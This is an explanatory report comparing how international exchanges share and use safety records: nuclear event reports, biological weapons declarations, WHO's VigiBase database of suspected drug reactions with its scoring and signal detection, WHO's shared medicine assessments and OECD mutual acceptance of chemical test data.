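Late and missing reports seem to be a long-standing worry. In the foreword to the summary for 2005–2008, the IAEA called it essential that national organisations provide enough resources for timely reporting. It repeated the sentence almost word for word in the edition for 2012–2014, and the two agencies used it again for 2015–2017, though it may have become a formula.

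### A lesson that travelled, and some that did not

In July 1992, steam from an open valve at the Barsebäck plant in Sweden tore insulation off nearby pipes. The debris clogged strainers that protect the emergency cooling pumps, much sooner than the designers had thought possible. Sweden kept five reactors shut until their operators had dealt with the weakness. In 1996, the American nuclear regulator asked operators of boiling-water reactors, the type at Barsebäck, to prevent similar clogging, and they installed much larger strainers.

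The exchange exists to get plants to change their equipment because of faults they have not yet suffered, as happened here. Regulators also discussed Barsebäck directly with one another and in NEA working groups, so it is unclear how much a written report in the database contributed.

Plants have learned other lessons less well. NEA and IAEA found that some events from 2015–2017 resembled ones reported in earlier years, and concluded that plants had not always applied the earlier lessons effectively. For example, countries continued to report design faults in emergency diesel generators, which supply power when a plant loses its connection to the grid, and manufacturing faults in their replacement parts. Some repeats are inevitable when hundreds of ageing reactors use similar components, and the agencies don't say how many there would have been without the exchange. Still, the repeats show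 that a report can reach its reader without changing what happens in the plant.

### What restricted access does

Both exchanges restrict who can read their records, so secrecy alone can't explain why one seems to have more readers. But the restrictions exclude different people, so their effects differ.

A nuclear plant operator that admits a mistake has most to fear from the press, litigants and political opponents. The most useful readers of its report are engineers and regulators who look after similar equipment elsewhere, and they can get a password. Closing the database to the public therefore removes much of the risk of reporting while excluding few of the readers who could act. NEA and IAEA say that the restriction encourages openness, including about the details of incidents. That is plausible, since pilots also report more freely when NASA protects them, but the agencies have no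 open version of the database for comparison. The public, however, has to trust a summary that the system's managers write.

Governments worry most about rival governments reading their biological weapons declarations, and any rival that belongs to the treaty can read the restricted files. A state that wants to hide something from its rivals has to leave it out, so the password gives it little reason to be more candid. The password does keep out university researchers and campaign groups, who might have the time to compare declarations that diplomats don't read. It also rules out using the translation software on about two thirds of declarations. In August 2025 the website had registered users from 126 member states, and the other 63 had nobody who could log in.

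Some restrictions are easy to defend. A precise account of how a reactor's defences failed could help a saboteur, and AI evaluators withhold some test details for similar reasons. But sensitive details can be protected without keeping everything closed. Several BWC delegations suggested that states could withhold the sensitive parts of a declaration and publish the rest, and the nuclear agencies already publish general lessons from reports that stay closed.

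### Why one set of records seems to have more readers

The two exchanges differ in nearly every way that might matter.

| | Biological declarations | Nuclear event reports |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 189 | 35 |
| Typical record | Inventory of laboratories and programmes | One event, with its causes and remedies |
| National official's task | Prepare the declaration | File reports and review those of others |
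| Regular meetings | On the treaty as a whole | On the reports |
| Central analysis | Filing statistics | Coding, studies and a public summary |
| What the reader wants | Signs of a threat | A way to avoid the same failure |

Both exchanges have some form of meetings and named officials, so these features alone seem less likely to explain why one exchange is used more than the other. BWC members meet often but don't use the meetings to go through the declarations, although 77% of those who answered the poll thought a collective discussion would be valuable. They also appoint national contact points, whose listed duties include preparing their own country's declaration but not reading those of other countries. For the records to get used, meetings therefore have to cover them, and someone has to be assigned to read them.

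Shared technology and national interest are harder to separate. A regulator whose reactors contain a certain pump has reason to read about that pump's failure abroad, both because the equipment is the same and because the regulator wants to avoid an accident at home. A biological declaration offers much less to act on. If it describes an ordinary vaccine factory, the reader has nothing to do, and a state with a secret weapons programme would leave that programme out of its declaration. Even an assigned reader with plenty of time might find little of use.

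The nuclear exchange also has far fewer members. Its 35 coordinators can get to know one another and discuss 80 reports in a week, which 189 states could hardly do with more than 100 long declarations in six languages. But the nuclear members also share an industry, a set of technical terms and a fear that an accident in one country will turn the public against reactors in the others. A small group of countries without those ties might read as little as the BWC's members do. These two cases cannot show whether the size of the group, its technology, its interests or its routine of assigned readers and meetings matters most, because the exchanges differ in all four.

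The evidence is also lopsided. In a poll, officials admitted that they rarely read BWC declarations. Evidence on the nuclear exchange comes mainly from the agencies that run it, which describe their meetings and studies and say that feedback has led to numerous improvements. The repeated events are a reason to run a similar poll of nuclear coordinators and plant engineers, whose answers might be less flattering.

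Changing one feature of the BWC system would be a better test than comparing two exchanges. In August 2025, members debated a draft that would let the secretariat compile factual information on the declarations. Switzerland wanted the compilation to cover the substance of the declarations as well as their number, so that members could follow trends. Bhutan supported analysis as long as it helped states to learn and did not rank their compliance. Iran wanted to exclude information from open sources, but excluding it would also make it harder to check what states had written. If members read more after such a report appeared, while technology, interests and membership stayed the same, that would be good evidence that central analysis is valuable.

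Members decide by consensus, so one or two governments can prevent the experiment. Their annual meeting in December 2025 closed on its first day because they could not agree on a programme of work (BWC Meeting of States Parties, *Draft report of the 2025 Meeting of States Parties*, 2025). About a dozen delegations commented on the breakdown, and CBW Events (2025) noted that none explicitly supported Russia's position.

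By August 2026, members had agreed on most of a wider package of reforms but were still arguing about the declarations. Russia pressed them to consider existing proposals, including its own for a form on military laboratories abroad, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). Several experts whom Shearer and colleagues interviewed thought Russia's proposal was politically motivated. A Peruvian facilitator then offered a text intended to balance changes to the declarations with voluntary measures (CBW Events, 2026). The working group's last scheduled session was due to run from 7 to 11 December 2026, before a conference in 2027 that can adopt its recommendations.

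## Side effects of medicines: the global database of suspected reactions

Specialists can read every report in the nuclear exchange because only about 80 arrive each year. VigiBase, WHO's database of suspected side effects, contained 42.4 million reports at the end of 2025 and has recently grown by more than three million a year. Nobody can read them all, so analysts use statistics to choose which combinations of medicine and reaction to investigate further. Poorer regions send few of the reports, and there is little evidence that their regulators use the database to make decisions.

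WHO set up its Programme for International Drug Monitoring in 1968, after the sedative thalidomide caused severe birth defects in thousands of children. Companies test a new medicine on a few thousand selected patients at most, so a reaction that affects one patient in 20,000 is usually discovered only after approval. A doctor who sees one such case can rarely tell whether the medicine caused it, but a few similar cases from several countries may justify an investigation.

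The Uppsala Monitoring Centre (UMC), an independent foundation with about 200 staff, runs the programme under an agreement between WHO and the Swedish government. It supports more than 180 member countries and regions.

### How reports reach Uppsala

Countries join voluntarily. Uppsala Monitoring Centre's *Being a member of the WHO Programme for International Drug Monitoring* explains that the health ministry or another authority sets up a national centre, which gets access to UMC's tools and expertise and must regularly send reports in return. Most reports start with a patient, doctor or pharmacist who suspects a reaction. They may tell the national centre directly or the manufacturer, which passes the report on.

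UMC also supplies VigiFlow, an online program that national centres can use to manage their own cases and send them to VigiBase, so staff don't have to enter the same case twice. In the Biosafety Clearing-House, by contrast, filing is often an extra task that doesn't help the official who does it.

Health workers and the public can report reactions through a phone app, VigiMobile. WHO's *Regulation and Prequalification* describes a workshop in Eritrea in October 2025 where more than 60 people prepared to replace paper forms with the app. Uganda had trained over 50 vaccine safety officers to use it that May. The regulator and the immunisation programme can see a report at the same time, so both have a reason to want the system to work.

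Larger authorities connect their own databases to the global one. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) has regularly forwarded reports from across the European Union to the World Health Organization (WHO) since 2017, according to EMA's *Transfer of data on suspected adverse reactions to WHO*.

### Where the reports come from

Panajotovikj and Mestres (2026) calculated in *Global patterns and trends in spontaneous reporting systems* that about 70% of the reports arrived in the last ten years. They divided the reports by WHO region, which is only a rough guide to national income. Their regional shares exclude reports on COVID-19 vaccines, which would distort the results.

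| WHO region | Share of reports |
|---|---|
| Americas | 43.7% |
| Europe | 26.7% |
| Western Pacific | 21.1% |
| South-East Asia | 4.1% |
| Eastern Mediterranean | 2.9% |
| Africa | 1.6% |

Africa and South-East Asia together contribute less than 6% of the reports, although more than a third of the world's people live there. Africa's share used to be smaller. *Challenges and lessons learned from four years of planning and implementing pharmacovigilance* puts sub-Saharan Africa's share at under 1% of all reports before October 2015.

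The mix of reports from African countries has also changed. Vaccines rose from 6.9% of the region's reports before 2015 to 34% afterwards, while antivirals fell from 42.7% to 17.8%. Panajotovikj and Mestres link the changes to the growing role of immunisation programmes and to HIV treatment programmes becoming routine. Reporting in the region therefore seems to depend heavily on a few large health programmes, and a reaction to an ordinary blood pressure tablet may be less likely to reach the database.

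A common benchmark for a minimally working national system is 100 reports per million people a year, or about 700 for Sierra Leone. *Pharmacovigilance systems in resource-limited settings* describes the country's reporting as poor, partly because health workers don't know about the scheme. VigiBase now receives about 400 reports per million people a year worldwide. Countries that aren't rich can reach such rates. The Egyptian Drug Authority counted 39,767 reports on medicines in 2025, three times as many as in 2021, and 11,431 on vaccines.

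VigiBase also depends on a few large contributors. About 11.1 million of its records, or 28% after removing duplicates, also appear in the main database of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The United States completed its withdrawal from WHO in January 2026, and according to AABB's *US Completes Withdrawal From WHO* (2026), the country will coordinate with WHO only in a limited way to finish the process. WHO could not compel the FDA to keep sending reports.

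### Scoring a report

UMC gives each report what it calls a completeness score, which measures how much useful information the report contains, not how many reactions go unreported.

Bergvall, Norén and Lindquist (2013), in *vigiGrade*, describe the method. Every report starts with a score of 1, and each missing piece of information multiplies the score by a factor below 1:

C = (1 − P₁) × (1 − P₂) × … × (1 − P₁₀)

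*P* is the penalty for each of ten items if it is missing, and zero if it is present. The two reports below are invented, but the penalties come from the paper.

| Item | Penalty if missing | Physician's report | Factor | Patient's report | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time from first dose to reaction | 50% | 6 days | 1 | Missing | 0.5 |
| Reason for treatment | 30% | Pneumonia | 1 | Missing | 0.7 |
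| Outcome | 30% | Recovered | 1 | Missing | 0.7 |
| Sex | 30% | Female | 1 | Female | 1 |
| Age | 30% | 54 | 1 | "Adult" | 0.9 |
| Dose | 10% | Missing | 0.9 | Missing | 0.9 |
| Country | 10% | Given | 1 | Given | 1 |
| Reporter's occupation | 10% | Physician | 1 | Patient | 1 |
| Type of report | 10% | Spontaneous | 1 | Spontaneous | 1 |
| Comments | 10% | Given | 1 | Missing | 0.9 |
| **Score** | | | **0.90** | | **0.18** |

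Missing dates carry the largest penalty because a reader who doesn't know whether the medicine came before the reaction can't judge whether it was the cause. If the patient had supplied the dates, the score would have doubled to 0.36. The entry "adult" lowers the score by only 10%, since a rough age is better than none. If a report names several medicines or reactions, UMC scores each suspected pair of medicine and reaction and takes the average.

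Bergvall and colleagues call a report well documented if it scores above 0.8. A report that lacks any of the five most important items scores at most 0.7, so it doesn't qualify, but one that lacks two of the minor items still qualifies with 0.81.

Three medically trained UMC experts chose the penalties by consensus, and the paper presents them as a starting point. A computer calculates the score from the coded fields, so a report gets no credit for a date that the doctor mentions only in the free-text description. It also gets full credit for a coded date even if the date is wrong.

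### What raised the scores

Only 13% of the 3.3 million reports that arrived between January 2007 and January 2012 were well documented. European countries sent 23% of all reports but 66% of the well-documented ones. Among countries with at least 1,000 reports, Italy had the highest share of well-documented reports, at 65%, and Tunisia, Spain, Portugal, Croatia and Denmark all exceeded 50%. The share was 10% for Nigeria and 2% for Peru. Tunisia's result suggests that a country doesn't have to be rich to write good reports.

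The leading countries followed up on reports that lacked detail. Staff at regional centres in Italy, Spain and Norway contacted the doctor or patient, and in Croatia the national centre did so. Much of the Italian and Spanish systems still ran on paper. Electronic reporting may also help, since 29% of reports that arrived through VigiFlow were well documented, compared with 11% of all reports in the same modern data format. But different countries and reporters use VigiFlow, so the software may not explain the whole difference.

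Worldwide, only 4% of reports from consumers were well documented, but in Denmark more than 60% were, slightly above the rate for Danish physicians. The Danish authority had built an online form that was easy to use and focused on the key facts. Consumers' reports were more complete than physicians' reports in at least one respect, since they gave the reason for treatment slightly more often.

Two of the largest improvements came from correcting technical faults. In 2011 the average score of American reports fell from 0.45 to 0.30 because the FDA's files had started to give the unit of age in a format that VigiBase could not read. That year all Italian reports in VigiBase lacked an outcome, so none could count as well documented. UMC noticed both problems through an early version of the score and told the authorities. Italy then resent all its reports with the outcomes included, which moved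 it to the top of the table. A national centre could hardly have found such a fault in its own records, because the information was present there.

Recent figures suggest only a small improvement worldwide. Panajotovikj and Mestres found an average score of 0.35 for reports before 2015 and 0.38 for later ones. Bergvall and colleagues had found an average of about 0.45, but the two studies evidently prepared the data differently, so the lower figures do not show that quality fell. Three quarters of the reports from 2025 scored 0.62 or less, so fewer than a quarter can have been well documented, though the best ones had improved.

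Some of the improvement is also superficial. The share of reports with an entry for the reason for treatment rose from 51% before 2015 to 69% afterwards. But the share with the entry "Product used for unknown indication" rose from 11% to 22%, which cancels more than half the gain. People required to fill in a field may write that they don't know.

Bergvall and colleagues also suggest that deadlines may have harmed the quality of reports. About 25% of reports before 1980 were well documented, and that share seems to have fallen around the time companies were first required to report. A company that must file within 15 days has less time to telephone the doctor. The timing alone doesn't prove the connection, because the mix of countries and reporters also changed.

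### How analysts find a signal

A signal is a suspicion that a medicine causes a particular reaction, strong enough to deserve investigation. VigiBase records only people who had a suspected reaction, and nobody knows how many others took the same medicine without one, so analysts can't calculate the risk directly. Instead, they check whether a reaction is reported more often with one medicine than with the rest.

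Suppose that a database contains 1,000,000 reports, of which 2,000 name a certain medicine and 5,000 describe liver failure. If the two had nothing to do with each other, the expected number of reports with both would be

2,000 × 5,000 / 1,000,000 = 10.

If analysts find 30 such reports, the observed count is three times the expected one. Panajotovikj and Mestres used a closely related calculation, the proportional reporting ratio, which compares the share of liver failure among the medicine's reports (1.5%) with its share among all other reports (about 0.5%). They flagged a pair if it had at least five reports and the lower end of the ratio's 95% confidence interval was above 1. In this example, the interval is about 2.1 to 4.3, so the pair would qualify.

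The ratio of observed to expected reports can mislead when the counts are small. If analysts expect 0.01 reports and find one, the ratio is 100, although a single report proves very little. One remedy is to add 0.5 to both counts, which reduces the ratio to 1.5 / 0.51, or about 2.9.

A high ratio still doesn't prove that the medicine did harm. Reports about a diabetes medicine often mention high blood sugar because the patients have diabetes. Many other pairs involve side effects already on the label. Panajotovikj and Mestres found 1,203,070 pairs in VigiBase that met their criteria, about 6,000 for every UMC employee. Someone with medical training has to decide which ones to investigate and then read the individual reports, and a report that scores 0.18 is of little help at that stage.

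### Missing and duplicate reports

The effect of under-reporting on the calculation depends on who fails to report. If every kind of report in the example fell by half, analysts would find 15 cases and expect five, so the ratio would still be three. If reports fell by nine tenths, the ratio would not change, but only three cases would remain, below the minimum of five. Uniform under-reporting therefore mainly delays the discovery of rare reactions.

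Selective under-reporting can hide a problem completely. If doctors didn't suspect the medicine and reported only 10 of the 30 liver failures, the observed and expected counts would match. A news story may have the opposite effect by prompting doctors to report one medicine's side effects while they ignore those of its competitors. Doctors are also more likely to report severe cases. Deaths appear in 10.5% of the VigiBase reports that give a medical outcome, but far fewer than one in ten side effects are fatal.

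In the Drug Safety Matters episode *#49 Rethinking ADR reporting in clinical practice*, the Swedish physician Mikael Hoffmann argues that campaigns against under-reporting fail because they don't address what motivates doctors, which is caring for the patient in front of them. He wants doctors to record reactions properly in the patient's electronic file, where the note helps the next doctor. VigiFlow offers national centres the same advantage at the next step of reporting. Hoffmann's approach would do less for clinics without electronic files.

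Duplicates, by contrast, inflate the count. A hospital may report a case to both the regulator and the manufacturer, which then reports it too. If analysts expect two cases and three occur, the ratio is 1.5. If each of the three is reported twice, the ratio doubles to three, and the six reports also take the drug-reaction pair past the five-report minimum.

Estimates of the share of duplicates in VigiBase vary with the method. In data from December 2022, *Evaluation of cardiovascular toxicity of the atezolizumab and bevacizumab combination* excluded 667,322 of 33.2 million reports (2%) that UMC suspected were duplicates. Three years later, Panajotovikj and Mestres removed about 2.9 million duplicates from 42.4 million reports (7%).

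Since 2014, the Uppsala Monitoring Centre has used a method in signal detection that compares pairs of reports. It adds points for details that match, subtracts points for those that differ, and flags pairs whose total exceeds a threshold as suspected duplicates. Panajotovikj and Mestres looked for reports that were identical or differed in one small respect, and treated a field that was blank in both as a match. Under that rule, two short reports about different patients with the same common reaction can easily look identical. Poor documentation may therefore lead analysts to discard genuine cases as duplicates, as well as making the remaining ones harder to interpret.

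### Who searches the database, and who acts

UMC's own analysts search VigiBase routinely. EMA says that it, EU member states and other countries consult the database when they investigate risks. Academic researchers also use it, for example in a 2026 study of antibiotic reports from lower-middle-income countries. Regulators with few staff also have access as members, but there is much less evidence of how they use it.

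The best example of a benefit to poorer countries involves artesunate with amodiaquine, a malaria treatment. In 2012 a researcher noticed 49 reports in VigiBase, sent by eight sub-Saharan African countries, of sudden movement disorders in people who had taken it. Six of the reports were about children. *Optimizing the East African Community's Medicines Regulatory Harmonization initiative in 2020–2022* recounts that these reports, together with the manufacturer's data, led to a new warning on the label.

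Patients in rich countries seldom take malaria medicines, so millions more reports from Europe and North America would probably not have revealed the problem. Pooling data helps a small country with medicines that people take everywhere, but finding problems with a medicine used mainly in Africa requires reports from Africa. A researcher found this pattern, though, and the account does not mention a national regulator running the search.

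National centres often find no signals of their own. *Strengths and Weaknesses of the Pharmacovigilance Systems in Three Arab Countries* found that those in Oman and Kuwait had detected none in five years, and no interviewee there mentioned this as a weakness. Both countries are fairly wealthy, so lack of money can't fully explain this. In Jordan, participants blamed the small number and poor quality of reports. One said that staff concentrated on collecting reports "without taking it for a further step of analysis and investigation".

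Small numbers of reports make analysis difficult. Even if Sierra Leone received its 700 reports a year, they would be spread over hundreds of medicines, and few pairs of medicine and reaction would reach five cases. A national centre could compare its few cases with the global data, but it would need someone who knows the methods and has time to use them. *Pharmacovigilance processes in low- and middle-income countries*, which drew on nine interviews and a survey of 50 people in 34 countries, found that analysis was a challenge for many of these countries. It recommends building on the analytical capacity they already have instead of creating parallel systems.

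Regulators in much of sub-Saharan Africa may also struggle to act on the signals they find, because the legal frameworks and procedures for collecting and evaluating reports don't fully function. *Understanding causes of incomplete reports of adverse drug reactions*, a study in Uganda, cites a 2023 review by Kiguba and colleagues which found that African regulators base few of their decisions about medicine safety on local data.

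A regulator that finds no signals itself can still protect patients by copying warnings from a larger authority, much as it can rely on another authority's assessment when it first approves a medicine. Oman and Kuwait may have done this during their five years without a signal. Copying takes little effort and often makes sense, but it fails for products that the larger authority has no reason to watch.

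In May 2026 the World Health Assembly adopted a resolution calling on countries to strengthen drug safety monitoring and their regulatory workforce (WHO, *79th World Health Assembly adopts resolution to strengthen pharmacovigilance*, 2026). The resolution also encourages them to use AI to detect safety signals, according to Health Policy Watch's *The Overlooked Decisions of the 79th World Health Assembly*. AI tools could shorten the list of drug-reaction pairs a small office must review, but they can't supply dates and diagnoses that a clinic didn't record.

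WHO will report on progress between 2028 and 2032. Its indicators for national systems already include the numbers of signals detected and regulatory actions taken. If those reports gave both figures for each country, they would show whether more regulators had begun to act on the data, which counts of members and records cannot show.

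## Medicines: assessments shared with regulators that cannot make their own

Regulators can also use another authority's assessment before a medicine goes on sale, and WHO runs an exchange for this purpose. WHO's staff assess the product and give their full reports to each participating regulator that has received an application for it. Each regulator makes its own decision and tells WHO the result.

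Regulators that read WHO's assessments have to report back, so WHO can count the decisions that followed from them. Few other secretariats can do this. By the end of 2025, regulators had made 1,712 registrations through this and closely related procedures, each allowing the sale of one product in one country, according to WHO's *Department of Regulation and Prequalification* (2026). But regulators met the main procedure's 90-day deadline only about half the time in 2025, and in Zimbabwe the procedure accounted for about one in twenty approvals between 2017 and 2019.

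### From WHO's reports to a national decision

WHO studies a manufacturer's data, inspects its factories and, if satisfied, adds the product to a list from which United Nations agencies can buy. This is called prequalification. The product still needs approval in every country where the manufacturer wants to sell it, and WHO (2026) estimates that 70% of countries have inadequate or weak systems for overseeing medicines and vaccines. In 2012 WHO began piloting the collaborative registration procedure so that those countries would not have to repeat its work. WHO (2016) sets out the steps:

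1. The regulator signs an agreement with WHO and names up to three members of staff, who each sign a confidentiality undertaking.
2. A manufacturer applies to the regulator with the technical file that WHO assessed. It also gives WHO written consent to share the reports with that country.
3. The regulator chooses whether to use the procedure for this product.
4. Within 30 days of receiving the consent, WHO puts its assessment, inspection and laboratory reports on a restricted website.
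5. The regulator checks that the product is the same as the one WHO assessed.
6. It approves or refuses the product within 90 calendar days. The clock stops while the manufacturer answers questions.
7. Within another 30 days, it reports the decision to WHO and explains any departure from WHO's conclusions.

WHO needs the manufacturer's consent because the full reports contain confidential details that public summaries leave out. The manufacturer discloses these details only to officials who have promised to protect them, and it can expect a faster decision in return. In an external assessment prepared for WHO in 2019, one interviewee said that access to the full reports had made the process more useful.

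The product counts as the same only if it has the same technical file, manufacturing process, quality specifications and essential instructions for use. The brand name and the language on the package may differ. Without this requirement, a regulator could use an assessment of tablets from one factory to approve tablets from another.

Regulators can choose how much work to do themselves when they rely on a WHO assessment, with options in WHO (2017) ranging from recognising WHO's conclusion to organising a second review. WHO advises them to confirm that the product is the same one it assessed and then study only what depends on local use, such as whether the tablets stay stable in the country's climate. A regulator can also reach the opposite conclusion from WHO if it gives its reasons.

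Unlike the secretariat of the Biosafety Clearing-House, WHO knows which decisions are outstanding, because it supplied the reports for each one. If a regulator misses the deadline without a valid explanation, WHO can raise the matter with the regulator's head.

A related procedure covers products assessed by other trusted authorities, such as the EMA or its Swiss counterpart, Swissmedic. WHO passes those authorities' unredacted reports to regulators, who then have 90 working days to decide (Roldão Santos, 2025, *Facilitated Regulatory Pathways through Reliance*).

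### How much time it saves

Sithole, Mahlangu and colleagues (2021) collected the dates for all products Zimbabwe's regulator registered from 2017 to 2019 for their paper *Evaluation of the Regulatory Review Process in Zimbabwe*. The regulator checks prequalified products against WHO's confidential reports. If another leading authority has approved a product, it does a shorter review using public reports. Other products get a full review.

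| Route | Median days to approval, 2017 (products) | 2018 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| WHO's procedure | 185 (5) | 164 (17) | 126 (7) |
| Shorter review with public reports | 298 (35) | 274 (36) | 272 (29) |
| Full review | 727 (142) | 612 (174) | 624 (105) |

In 2019, approval through WHO's procedure took about a fifth as long as a full review. These times include the weeks that manufacturers spent answering questions, so the regulator may have met its 90-day limit even though the median was 126 days.

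The procedure probably doesn't explain the whole difference. Manufacturers of prequalified products had already answered WHO's questions and corrected their files, while the products in full review had no approval from a leading authority. The sample of seven products is also small. But all applications except fast-tracked ones joined the same queue, so special treatment is unlikely to explain most of the gap.

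Confidential reports also appear to save more time than public ones in the table, but the comparison is again between different products. New medicines and biological products usually went through the shorter review, while products in WHO's procedure were typically generics.

The time saved applied to only 29 of about 550 approvals. The regulator's 18 reviewers, none of them a physician, still had to review most applications in full.

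For other countries, the 2019 external assessment compared registration times before and after the procedure began. Median times in sub-Saharan Africa had been one to two years. In 2017, 59 of the 123 registrations through the procedure took less than 90 days and 41 took more than 120. This before-and-after comparison is weaker evidence than a comparison of routes within the same year, because regulators were improving in other ways too. Zimbabwe, for example, cut more than 100 days from its full reviews between 2017 and 2018.

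WHO's more recent figures show no steady improvement. Regulators decided on 58% of prequalified products within the target time in 2023, 69% in 2024 and 53% in 2025. WHO (2026) gives a median of 71 days for diagnostic tests, which have their own version of the procedure.

Membership has grown much faster than use. The main procedure had 34 participants in August 2018 and 70 at the end of 2025, counting the Caribbean Community as one. Participants registered 114 prequalified medicines in 2025, down from 123 in 2017. The 2025 total of 198 registrations also includes 38 diagnostic tests, 41 products from the sister procedure, four products for controlling disease-carrying insects and one vaccine.

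Regulators can decide quickly when everyone prepares in advance, as they did for lenacapavir, a recent HIV drug. The EMA, WHO and the manufacturer began planning in 2024. After the European assessment, Zambia reviewed the drug in 12 working days and approved it for HIV prevention on 4 November 2025. Zimbabwe took 18 working days, and four more African countries approved it through the procedure before the end of the year. These approvals were exceptional, since Roldão Santos reports a median of 111 working days for the sister procedure in 2025, including the manufacturers' time.

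South Africa received its application in March 2025, while the European assessment was still under way, and used its own procedure. It approved the drug at the end of October, days before Zambia did. Relying on the European assessment saved Zambia months of work, but Zambia did not approve the drug any sooner than South Africa because it had to wait for the European assessors to finish.

### Where the procedure stalls

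A regulator can't start the procedure itself, because WHO shares nothing until a manufacturer applies and gives consent. The manufacturer must also pay the usual national fee in each country, according to WHO's *Collaborative Registration Procedure for prequalified medicines and vaccines*. *The cost of entry*, a study of registration fees, cites earlier research on 34 countries that found lower fees in poorer countries. But it notes that some markets may still be too small for a manufacturer to recover the cost.

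East African regulators receive few applications for the newest medicines. *Evaluation of the review models and approval timelines of authorities* found that only one country in the region received applications for medicines with new active substances in 2020 and 2021. More populous countries also received more applications overall. A faster review lowers the cost of entering a small market without increasing the number of customers there.

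Other delays arise because regulators may repeat any part of WHO's assessment or inspect the factories again. One interviewee in the 2019 assessment complained that two or three countries insisted on their own standards and didn't answer requests under the procedure. One country's regulator decided on all 15 products within 90 days, while another's took more than 120 days every time. Five countries had adopted the procedure strongly and about eight to a limited extent, but in the rest it had not yet sped up registration as intended. The assessors blamed shortages of staff and skills, and in some places national rules, none of which better reports from WHO would fix.

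The requirement that products be the same can also exclude some that WHO has assessed. Countries have different rules for labels and instructions, according to *Improving the efficiency of the regulatory approvals of HIV in vitro diagnostics*. So a manufacturer may have to change a test to satisfy a national rule, and the changed version may no longer qualify for the procedure.

After approval, the version of a product registered in a country can also diverge from the one WHO has accepted. A manufacturer may move production to another factory, change an ingredient supplier or extend the shelf life. Once WHO accepts such a change, the manufacturer has 30 days to submit it to any country that requires its own approval. Each regulator then has 30 days from receiving WHO's information to report that its registered version no longer matches WHO's. If it reports nothing, WHO assumes that it has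 accepted the change. This spares overworked regulators some paperwork, but WHO can't tell whether a regulator that doesn't reply has agreed to the change or hasn't read the message.

Vaccines change more often after approval than other medicines, and several vaccine manufacturers told the 2019 assessors that the procedure handled changes poorly. For some, this was the main reason not to use it. Regulators registered one prequalified vaccine through the procedure in 2024 and one in 2025, when WHO's target was 35. WHO relaunched the vaccine procedure in 2025. The first approval took 23 working days, and 11 more applications were in progress at the end of the year, so it is too early to judge the relaunch.

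### Chemical tests that countries have to accept

The OECD runs a stricter system for safety tests on chemicals, including pesticides and industrial substances. Under Mutual Acceptance of Data, a country must accept a test from another participant if the laboratory followed the OECD's test guidelines and its principles of Good Laboratory Practice, as APEC's *OECD Mutual Acceptance of Data for Chemicals* explains. The OECD's governing council made this binding through its decisions. All 38 OECD members and seven other countries take part.

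The test guidelines specify the method, such as how to expose animals to a substance and what to measure. AI safety institutes are also seeking a common method in joint testing exercises. But a common method isn't enough to make a foreign result trustworthy, because a laboratory may follow it carelessly or invent the data. Good Laboratory Practice therefore sets rules for how a laboratory plans a study, records what happened and stores the original data. Government inspectors visit laboratories to check compliance and compare finished studies with the raw records.

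Inspectors also exchange information across borders, as a diagram from Japan's agriculture ministry shows, and countries send experts to evaluate one another's inspection programmes. A regulator in Tokyo can rely on the Spanish inspectors who visit a laboratory in Madrid, without having to know the laboratory itself. If the regulator doubts a study, it can ask the inspectors to audit it.

The OECD's *Saving Costs in Chemicals Management* (2019) estimates that the organisation's work on chemical safety saves more than €309 million a year. On its website, the OECD credits the whole amount to Mutual Acceptance of Data, although the report describes it as the total for all this work. An earlier estimate, from 2006–2008 data, was €177 million after costs.

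The result depends on what would have happened without the system, which nobody can observe. The OECD assumes that companies would otherwise have to repeat 30% of the testing on industrial chemicals. It estimates that a basic set of tests on a new chemical costs €250,000, so repeating 30% of it would cost €75,000. If the true share were 15%, the saving on industrial chemicals would be half as large. Companies receive much of the benefit, which gives them a reason to support the system. It also reduces the number of animals used in testing.

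A country that accepts a foreign test still has to interpret the results. It can't demand another rat study, but it can ban a chemical that the other country allowed based on the same results. The system is therefore of limited help to a regulator without toxicologists. WHO's procedure is voluntary and covers far fewer decisions, but it gives a regulator expert conclusions as well as evidence.

### The dispute over reliance

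Supporters of reliance argue that small authorities waste scarce skills when they repeat work another regulator has done competently. *Registration and local production of essential medicines in Uganda* reports that 96% of the medicines on the country's 2012 register were imported, and that Uganda used to inspect every manufacturer, wherever it was. Since 2016, Uganda has instead reviewed documents when the factory is in a country with a well-established regulator, which frees its inspectors to visit other factories. But about 60% of the registered medicines came from India, which the study did not count among those countries, so many inspections were still necessary.

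One objection is that many countries may copy the same mistake. In an invented example, ten regulators receive applications for a medicine with a hidden flaw. Each regulator has a 20% chance of missing the flaw if it reviews the medicine alone, while a better-equipped international assessor has a 2% chance.

| | Ten separate reviews | Ten regulators relying on one assessor |
|---|---|---|
| Average number that approve the flawed medicine | 2 | 0.2 |
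| Chance that all ten approve it | About 1 in 10 million | 1 in 50 |

Reliance reduces the average number of wrong approvals by 90%, but makes it far more likely that every country will be wrong at once. The first column overstates the safety of separate reviews because it is calculated as if the regulators' errors were independent, although they all read the manufacturer's data. A regulator that spots a flaw protects the other nine only if it warns them.

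WHO's procedure includes a way to pass on such warnings. Regulators must explain any departure from WHO's conclusions and report when they suspend or cancel a registration. WHO alerts the other countries that approved the product through the procedure, and also tells them when it removes a product from its own list. But an official who merely copies WHO's conclusion won't find a flaw to report, so the procedure works better when some participants look closely at parts of the file.

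The risk also depends on how good the assessor is. *Combating poor-quality anti-malarial medicines* cites a 2008 survey in which 3 of 83 WHO-prequalified medicines failed quality tests, compared with 29 of 48 that were not prequalified. Better manufacturers may be more likely to seek prequalification, so WHO's checks may not account for the whole difference. Still, a regulator choosing which applications to examine closely would have good reason to start with products WHO had not assessed.

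Another objection is that officials who only compare files may never learn to assess a medicine. WHO replies that its reports serve as worked examples for training. In Zimbabwe, staff from the country's regulator took part in WHO's assessments and inspections, according to *Efficient regulatory approval of two novel HIV prevention interventions*. WHO has also hosted 79 fellows from 22 countries since 2006, most of them as assessors of medicines. But training helps an authority only while it can keep the people it trains. Sithole and colleagues found that Zimbabwe's regulator had two reviewers with doctorates in 2014, and that both had left the review team by 2019.

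Some authorities have become stronger while relying on others' assessments. WHO rates the regulatory systems of nine African countries as stable and well-functioning for at least some products, and eight of those countries take part in the procedure. Most other African countries take part too, so this doesn't show that reliance made the eight stronger. A convincing test would compare how well officials assess an unfamiliar medicine before and after several years of reliance.

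Depending on WHO also carries a financial risk. Rethink Priorities' *An overview of WHO Prequalification* estimates that the health fund Unitaid provides about half of the programme's money and the Gates Foundation about a fifth. In 2025, amid cuts in aid, WHO's regulation and prequalification department lost 35 experienced staff. WHO ultimately wants national and regional authorities to take over from prequalification. Those that can't assess medicines by then will need to rely on another authority, and the sister procedure is one way to do so.

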